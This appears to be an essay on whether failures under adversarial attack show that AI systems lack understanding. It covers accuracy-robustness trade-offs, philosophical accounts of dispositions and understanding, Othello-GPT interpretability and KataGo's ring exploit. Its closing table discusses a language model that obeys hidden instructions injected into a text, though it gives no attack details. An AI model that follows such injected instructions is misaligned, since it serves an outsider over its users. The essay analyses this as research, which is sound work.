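Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs. One strong feature, such as a visible shape, points to the right answer 95% of the time, and an attacker can't reverse it. There are also a great many weak features, like the faint brightness differences in the earlier example of grainy grey pictures. Together they are right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse them all. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for any classifier

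> robust accuracy ≤ 19 × (1 − ordinary accuracy)

A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. The limit falls to 19% at 99% ordinary accuracy and to 1.9% at 99.9%.

The reason is easiest to see at 99% accuracy. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of cases. To be wrong only 1% of the time overall, the classifier must get at least four-fifths of those cases right, which means following the weak features instead of the strong one. When an attacker reverses the weak features of a typical cat, the result looks exactly like a dog with a misleading strong feature, and the classifier has learned to label at least four-fifths of such cases as dogs.

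This classifier weighs the evidence correctly, since "dog" would have been the best answer if nobody had tampered with the picture. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right 95% of the time with or without an attack, but it would be less accurate than this one on untampered pictures. The example fits the different-features view, and the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that real networks use features of this kind.

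Yang and colleagues dispute that the conflict is built into real tasks. In the toy task, the two classes overlap, and the attack has to be at least as large as the distance between the averages of the weak features. In real datasets, the classes are much farther apart than the usual attacks can reach. Yang and colleagues blame training methods instead. On photographs of house numbers, they added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to one robust training method. Ordinary accuracy rose from 92% to 94% and robust accuracy from 54% to 62%.

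Both sides may be right, because a perfect classifier can exist in principle even if the networks we know how to train gain accuracy by relying on fragile features. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers of large photographs and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On the line fitted to the results of one attack, a rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% reduces the change an attacker must make to an image by about two-thirds.

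### A guarantee that grows with capacity

Recent theory has also produced a result in favour of larger models. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. They analysed a simplified language model that learns to predict a number from other numbers, and let an opponent shift the range of tasks it meets. Their bound has the form

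> worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + A × ρ × √(d/m) + B × ρ² / √N + a small remainder

where ρ is the size of the shift, d the number of dimensions in the task, m the model's capacity, N the number of examples in the prompt, and A and B are constants. For a given amount of extra error, the shift that the model can safely tolerate grows at least as the square root of m. Four times the capacity therefore doubles the guarantee.

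This supports the capability view in one simple setting. But the opponent changes which tasks come up rather than altering individual inputs, and the benefit of capacity depends on assuming that larger models are less sensitive to such changes. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real language models by mislabeling some of the examples in the prompt. With eight examples, the share of wrong labels that models in one family could tolerate rose from 44% at 0.5 billion parameters to 59% at 3 billion. With four examples, the 3-billion-parameter model tolerated slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter model.

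A model that keeps its answers when most of the examples contradict them must be relying on what it had already learned, which may be sensible but isn't robust learning from examples.

There is less theory about how real networks become robust. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that most analyses of adversarial training use simplified settings. One is "lazy" training, in which the parameters hardly move from their starting values. A 2022 proof shows that networks trained this way remain vulnerable.

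### Separating these causes from missing understanding

Researchers can test whether rare errors explain an attack by measuring how often a model fails under random noise and using that rate to calculate how far away the nearest error should be. If attacks succeed at about that distance, they add little to the noise results, though it would still be unclear why the model fails under noise that doesn't mislead people. If attacks succeed with much smaller changes, rare errors alone don't explain them.

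If a shortage of data is the cause, the same network should become robust as it trains on more examples, including against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. That alone wouldn't show that it understood beforehand, since the extra examples may have taught it the rule, as they did with the simpler sphere network. If weak features are the cause, ordinary training on pictures made so that only the visible shape predicts the label should produce a robust network. Nakkiran's nearly black and nearly white pictures came close to this, but the network was still easy to fool because some labels in the training set were wrong.

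Tasks with an exact rule, such as comparing the lengths of two words or counting the liberties of a group in Go, make it easiest to test whether a system lacks understanding. There is plenty of data for such tasks, and a system that follows the rule makes no errors for an opponent to find, so neither the geometry nor the conflict between accuracy and robustness makes failure unavoidable. Failures that all follow from one faulty method, such as counting a ring's liberties twice, show what the system learned in place of the rule, while scattered failures that disappear when the system tries again are more likely to be slips.

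## Which concepts of understanding are compatible with the gap

Whether a failure under attack shows that a system doesn't understand its subject depends on what understanding is. Most philosophers who study understanding think it takes more than knowing separate facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts knowing that it is raining, which takes only a glance out of the window, with seeing how a jolt to the table and the spilt coffee are connected. Philosophers disagree about what seeing a connection consists of, and their answers imply different things about how well a system that understands should perform against an opponent.

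### Reliable success on ordinary cases

The simplest proposal is that a system understands a subject if it reliably answers ordinary questions about that subject correctly. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) develops a version of this with language models in mind. A tester first decides which questions are in scope. The system needs a passing grade overall and must almost never give a ridiculous answer, though it may get some questions wrong or admit that it doesn't know. Nobody can ask every question, so the tester takes a random sample. For example, if 3,000 random questions produce no ridiculous answers, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 questions in scope would produce one.

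This concept requires good average-case performance and implies almost nothing about the worst case, because an attacker can search for the questions that a random sample is likely to miss. Calling a clearly photographed panda a gibbon is a ridiculous answer, but a classifier could give that answer whenever an attacker wanted it to and still hardly ever give it on ordinary photographs.

The main difficulty is that a model can do well on a test by using clues unrelated to the ability being tested. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a test in which a model reads an argument and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. One argument is that felons should be able to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose full citizenship for life. The two statements are that grand theft auto is a felony and that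 it isn't. The language model BERT did nearly as well as people on this test. Then researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the questions to remove this clue, BERT did no better than guessing.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a more extreme case, a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would pass any test of ordinary conversation, but few people would say it understood anything. Reliable success is a poor definition of understanding, though it can be good evidence of it, especially on hard and unfamiliar problems.

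### An ability that needs suitable conditions

The philosopher Alison Hills thinks that understanding why something is true is a matter of "cognitive control". Someone might believe a friend who says that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hills thinks that understanding requires being able to work with this relationship, for instance by drawing further inferences from it.

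People can only exercise an ability in the right conditions. Ernest Sosa, a philosopher who explains knowledge in terms of competence, divides a complete competence into skill, shape and situation. His example in *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016) is competitive archery. Archers have to shoot when their turn comes, however tired they are and whatever the light, and an archer who misses in the dark hasn't lost any skill.

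On this concept, a system that understands should succeed in suitable conditions and may fail in others. A large gap between average-case and worst-case performance is therefore compatible with understanding if the attacks create unsuitable conditions. It is hard to determine whether they do, and philosophers who study dispositions have worked on a very similar problem.

A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck. A glass wrapped in packing material doesn't break when struck, but most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say that the packing "masks" the disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) also describes "mimickers", which produce the same result without the disposition. In David Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone nearby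 who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. Striking the dish leads to its destruction, but the dish isn't fragile.

The dispute about AI has much the same form. Supporters of the capability view think attacks mask a competence the model still has, while sceptics think the model's ordinary successes only mimic understanding, as BERT's did.

We can use "standard conditions" to tell a masked ability from a missing one only if we can describe those conditions without mentioning success. Otherwise, saying that a real ability appears under them is trivial, like saying that a glass breaks when struck unless it doesn't. Requiring only that the ability appear under "ideal conditions" is too permissive. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* reports an objection from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that paper would count as fragile, because a sheet of it would break when dropped if the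 conditions were ideal for its breaking. By the same reasoning, every model would count as understanding everything, since some conditions would be ideal for its getting the answer right.

We could instead include the exception in the disposition. The glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, and the classifier is disposed to recognise pandas when nobody has tampered with the picture. This is accurate, but we would have to give up the simpler claim that the classifier can recognise pandas. Turyn also points out that infinitely many things can mask a disposition, so nobody could finish the list of exceptions.

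A better defence would show that the attack interrupted a process that would otherwise have led to the right answer. Researchers showed something like this for the clock-arithmetic network, where memorised answers interfered with a general method. Failures due to chance don't count as interruptions. When a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its tendency to land tails. Similarly, if a model gets a problem wrong 1.5% of the time without an attack, we don't need an attack to explain one more mistake.

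Cases where the interference comes from inside the system are less clear. Turyn gives the example of drunkenness, an internal state that interferes with some of a person's abilities. The philosopher Sungho Choi denies that anything internal to an object can interfere with its dispositions in this way. He would say that a glass isn't fragile if something in its own make-up would toughen it whenever anyone struck it. KataGo, the Go program that loses to rings, seems more like this glass than like a drunk person, because nobody tampers with the board and the program's faulty way of judging rings doesn't wear off.

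In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) propose instead that an object has a disposition if it would behave in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of cases. One of their reasons is the problem of "Achilles' heels". A very tough concrete block might shatter if it landed on one particular corner at exactly the wrong angle. We wouldn't call the block fragile, even though an opponent who knew about the corner could break it every time. By this standard, a classifier that fails on one in a million of the possible changes to each photograph can still recognise what photographs show.

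But there are infinitely many cases, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each one. Large rings are very rare in natural Go games, but they occur in nearly every game against an opponent who knows about them. Turyn suggests that people can rightly use different weightings. An interior designer can truly say that a television is disposed to break when dropped, and a construction worker can truly deny it, because they have different circumstances in mind. Similarly, someone who sorts holiday photographs and someone who guards a building could reach opposite verdicts on the same classifier without disagreeing about how it behaves.

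### Success across all relevant variations

Mechanics who understand engines can work on one they have never seen. They can anticipate how a change to one part will affect the others, and when it will make no difference. The philosopher Stephen Grimm compares this kind of understanding to having a map of what depends on what, and being able to adjust it as things change. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, similarly says that someone who understands why something is so must be able to form rational intentions using the explanation "across a range of conceivable conditions".

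If we call the range R, a strict version of this requirement is

> f(x) is right for every x in R

Suppose R contains every ordinary input and every version of it that an attacker could make with the changes in S. Understanding then requires perfect worst-case robustness, so a system that understands should show no gap. This concept best supports the sceptics' premise that understanding brings robustness, because an adversarial example changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, and Grimm's mechanics know, among other things, what doesn't matter.

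It is hard to decide who or what should set R. In Go, the rules could set it, since they determine which positions are legal. A system's users could also set it. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context‑Sensitivity to Interests*, argues that understanding is the ability to manipulate a representation of the world to satisfy whatever interests are salient in the context. If so, a classifier in a hospital might have to handle changes that wouldn't matter for one in a toy.

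The theory of knowledge offers another way to limit the range. Emily Sullivan argues that we know a traffic light is red only if we would also have got its colour right in situations close to the actual one. We could require understanding to hold in nearby situations too. An attack would then count as nearby for a classifier that strangers have a reason to fool, but not for one that sorts a single family's photographs.

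It also matters whether an attack changes the thing to be understood or only the way information about it reaches the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this distinction, which John Greco drew, with a car's fuel gauge. The driver uses the gauge to form beliefs, but those beliefs are about the fuel. If somebody tampered with the gauge, the driver would be wrong about how much fuel was left but might still understand how the engine uses it.

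Altering the pixels in a photograph of a panda changes the classifier's information about the panda but not the panda itself. A ring of stones on a Go board, by contrast, is part of the game, and KataGo receives the position exactly as it is. KataGo's mistake is therefore stronger evidence of a failure to understand its subject than the classifier's mistake is. This difference doesn't fully excuse the classifier, since its whole job is to interpret photographs, and we would expect competence at that job to include some understanding of how photographs can mislead.

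With a sensible range, requiring success in every case is still very demanding. Even the best Go player sometimes misjudges a position, and a single misjudgement would mean failing the test. Requiring success in nearly every case avoids this, but then we again have to decide how to weight the cases.

### A representation of how the subject works

In *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one could modify in small ways to draw useful inferences about the thing or to manipulate it. The context determines which inferences count as useful.

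Researchers can look for such representations in a machine by examining its internal activity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews this research and distinguishes three levels of understanding. At the first level, conceptual understanding, a model connects different appearances of the same thing. For example, the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had a pattern of activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text in several languages and in pictures. At the second level, a model keeps track of facts about the world. At the highest level, it finds a principle that unites many facts, as the clock-arithmetic network did.

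Their main example of keeping track is Othello-GPT. Researchers trained this small language model only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which one move can flip many discs. The model learned to produce legal moves, even after an opening left out of its training. Other researchers could work out the state of all 64 squares almost perfectly from its internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it was evidently using its representation of the board to choose moves.

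Even so, it didn't always rely on that representation. Near the end of a game, it seemed to switch to simpler rules of thumb, possibly because they were good enough by then. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms that operate at the same time without much central control. In one study, researchers found a circuit that processed the logical form of arguments correctly, but other mechanisms could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations".

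This concept therefore implies little about either kind of performance. A system can represent its subject well and also use shortcuts, and an opponent can search for inputs on which the shortcuts determine the output. A successful attack can't show by itself that the representation is missing, because finding that out requires examining the system's internals.

The concept may include too much. In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) imagines someone who invents a detailed story in which Indian elephants evolved from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the ocean. The storyteller can modify the story and draw many inferences from it, but still does not understand how elephants evolved. Kelp thinks this would hold even if the story happened to be true.

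It is also unclear how much influence a representation needs to have for a system to count as understanding. If shortcuts overrode it nearly every time, it would be odd to say that the system understood. Beckmann and Queloz think that language models have some real understanding, but that we can't trust it as we would a person's. Their reason is that people can override their rules of thumb and look for a few principles that explain a lot.

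### Grasp through human concepts

Mitchell and Krakauer say that human understanding is based on concepts, which they describe as mental models of categories, situations, events and ourselves. These models include knowledge of causes, need little data and compress a great deal, as Newton's explanation of planetary motion by gravity does. People use them to generalise, draw analogies and work out what would have happened if things had been different. Some concepts may also require a body, such as the concept of a tickle, which a language model can write about but has never felt.

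A system with human concepts should do well on ordinary cases and on altered cases that people handle easily, and its mistakes should resemble ours. An attack that produces a mistake no person would make is therefore evidence that the system lacks human concepts. Mitchell and Krakauer call such brittleness a key sign that earlier AI systems lacked understanding. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a system might have our concept of a panda but a strange way of seeing. For image classifiers, however, there is also evidence from ordinary disagreements, since even the most robust ones disagreed with people about pictures that people found fairly easy to classify.

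The main difficulty is that this concept may measure how similar a system is to us instead of how well it understands. Mitchell and Krakauer themselves ask whether it would still make sense to call a machine's statistical correlations "spurious" if those correlations gave it abilities equivalent to ours. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a possible example of an alien kind of intuition.

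### Degrees and kinds of understanding

Understanding may also come in degrees. Kelp's ideal is to know everything about something and have that knowledge well connected. The closer someone comes to this, the better they understand. To show how much connections matter, Kelp imagines a person who learns four facts, each from a different source and in a different language, that together explain why a substance turned litmus paper red. The person understands very little until they put the facts together.

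Kelp thinks that when we simply say that someone understands, this is true if they know enough for the task that matters in the context, assuming they also have the necessary skills and use them in "suitably favourable conditions". We might say that a child understands the geography of Scotland when talking about a school exam, but not when choosing a professor of geography. Kelp also discusses students with dyslexia, who may understand the material but be unable to show it in the usual ways.

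A concept of understanding that comes in degrees fits KataGo better than an all-or-nothing one. KataGo has learned a great deal about Go, but its knowledge is poorly connected, since little of what it has learned about ordinary fights carries over to rings of stones. Even with a graded concept, we still have to decide whether an opponent's input counts as a favourable condition before we can say what attacks show about understanding.

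Understanding may also vary along more than one scale. *Muddy understanding* (Wilkenfeld, 2017) treats accurate representation and ability as separate standards. Christoph Baumberger's *Explicating objectual understanding* uses three: how well someone can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person is in relying on it. If a new model improves on one scale but not another, there may be no single answer to whether it understands more than the old one.

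Mitchell and Krakauer go further and suggest that AI has produced new kinds of understanding. One attraction of this idea is that it avoids the yes-or-no question of whether models understand, on which researchers are split. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey in which 51% of 480 language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

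We risk inventing a new kind of understanding for every system, even a calculator that displays random digits. A new kind should at least help us predict where a system will succeed and fail. The theory that KataGo counts a ring's liberties more than once helps us make such predictions. To make them for image classifiers, we would need to know more about where their invisible patterns come from.

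### Applying the concepts to four systems

The table gives verdicts on whether KataGo understands which groups will survive, whether an ordinary image classifier understands what photographs show, whether a language model understands a text whose hidden instructions it obeys, and whether Claude understands the mathematics in its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For the language model, understanding the text includes recognising who wrote the instructions.

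"Refuted" means the attacks show that the system doesn't understand in this sense. "Open" means the attacks are relevant but haven't settled the matter. "Untouched" means they give no real evidence against understanding.

| Concept of understanding | Go program | Image classifier | Model that obeys injected text | Model that proves a theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable success on ordinary cases | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
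| Ability in suitable conditions | Refuted for rings, untouched for ordinary fights | Open, since altered pictures may not be suitable conditions | Open, since it may have mistaken who wrote the instructions | Untouched, since hidden instructions don't test mathematics |
| Success across all relevant variations | Refuted, since rings are legal positions | Refuted if the range includes altered pictures | Refuted if it mistook who wrote the instructions | Open until someone tries distractions made for this model |
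| Representation of the subject's structure | Open, though its play suggests a representation with a fault | Open, since the source of its patterns is unclear | Untouched for what the text says, open for who wrote it | Untouched |
| Human concepts | Refuted, since a beginner's concept covers rings | Probably refuted | Open, since forged memos fool people too | Untouched, though poor explanations count against it |

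KataGo is the clearest case because its failures are hard to excuse. A Go player's ability should show in a legal position against an opponent who is trying to win. It would be hard to call those conditions unsuitable without leaving the claim that KataGo understands Go with almost no content.

Most of the verdicts on the model that obeys injected text depend on whether it knew that an outsider wrote the instruction, and we can't tell that from the attack alone.

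The verdicts on the theorem prover are favourable partly because we lack evidence of how it handles irrelevant text, since the published experiments used older models. Proving one theorem, even one this hard, is also weak evidence of reliability. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the Tier 4 problems but only two of the 68 open Erdős problems, so its success rate depends heavily on which problems we count as ordinary.

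### Does a weaker concept rescue the machine by definition?

Sceptics may suspect that defenders of AI choose their concept of understanding to suit the result. When a machine fails, defenders can always find a weaker concept that the failure doesn't contradict.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who picks the concept, or decides which conditions are suitable, after seeing the attack. It is also a good reason not to define understanding as reliable success on ordinary cases, since BERT would have met that definition before researchers changed the questions.

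It is less fair to the other concepts, which philosophers mostly developed for different purposes. Hills's example was about giving to charity, the literature on masks began with examples such as glasses and poisons, and Kelp was writing about scientific inquiry. Their concepts also exclude some cases that look like understanding. A student who has memorised an explanation but can't do anything with it fails Hills's test, and KataGo fails the ability test for rings. We can apply such a test fairly by stating the suitable conditions before anyone attacks the system and using the same standard for people.

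Sceptics can also guarantee their conclusion by choosing a concept of understanding that no machine could satisfy. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco, for example, require a subject who is aware of meaning. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, requires skills that one is responsible for having, and it would be hard to establish that a machine is responsible for its skills. These may be good accounts of understanding, but the gap between capability and robustness adds no support to a sceptical case that rests on them.

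### Would people pass a worst-case test?

If understanding required success on every input an opponent could devise, hardly anyone would understand anything. People fall for optical illusions and trick questions. They also tend to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, much as the language model did with the apples. People misjudge their own understanding too. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, they often think they know how a helicopter stays up or how pedals move a bicycle, and are badly wrong.

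This is a convincing objection to a worst-case test with no limits. But sceptics can ask only that a machine withstand the changes that people withstand. A Go beginner who has heard that rings of stones can be captured will watch out for this, and changing each pixel by an invisible amount doesn't make people mistake a panda for a gibbon. KataGo and ordinary image classifiers fail this weaker test too.

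The comparison is still somewhat unfair to machines, because nobody can make copies of a person and try millions of inputs on them. We don't know how well people would do if someone could. The test also favours human senses. Some birds see contrasts in plumage that are invisible to us, and a set of pictures that differed only in those contrasts would be easy for them and impossible for us. We would reasonably answer that we know what birds are and just can't see the difference. A defender of the image classifier can say something similar, since the classifier receives the same picture as we do but is sensitive to different things in it. That defence doesn't work for KataGo, because the beginner and the program have the same information about the stones on the board.
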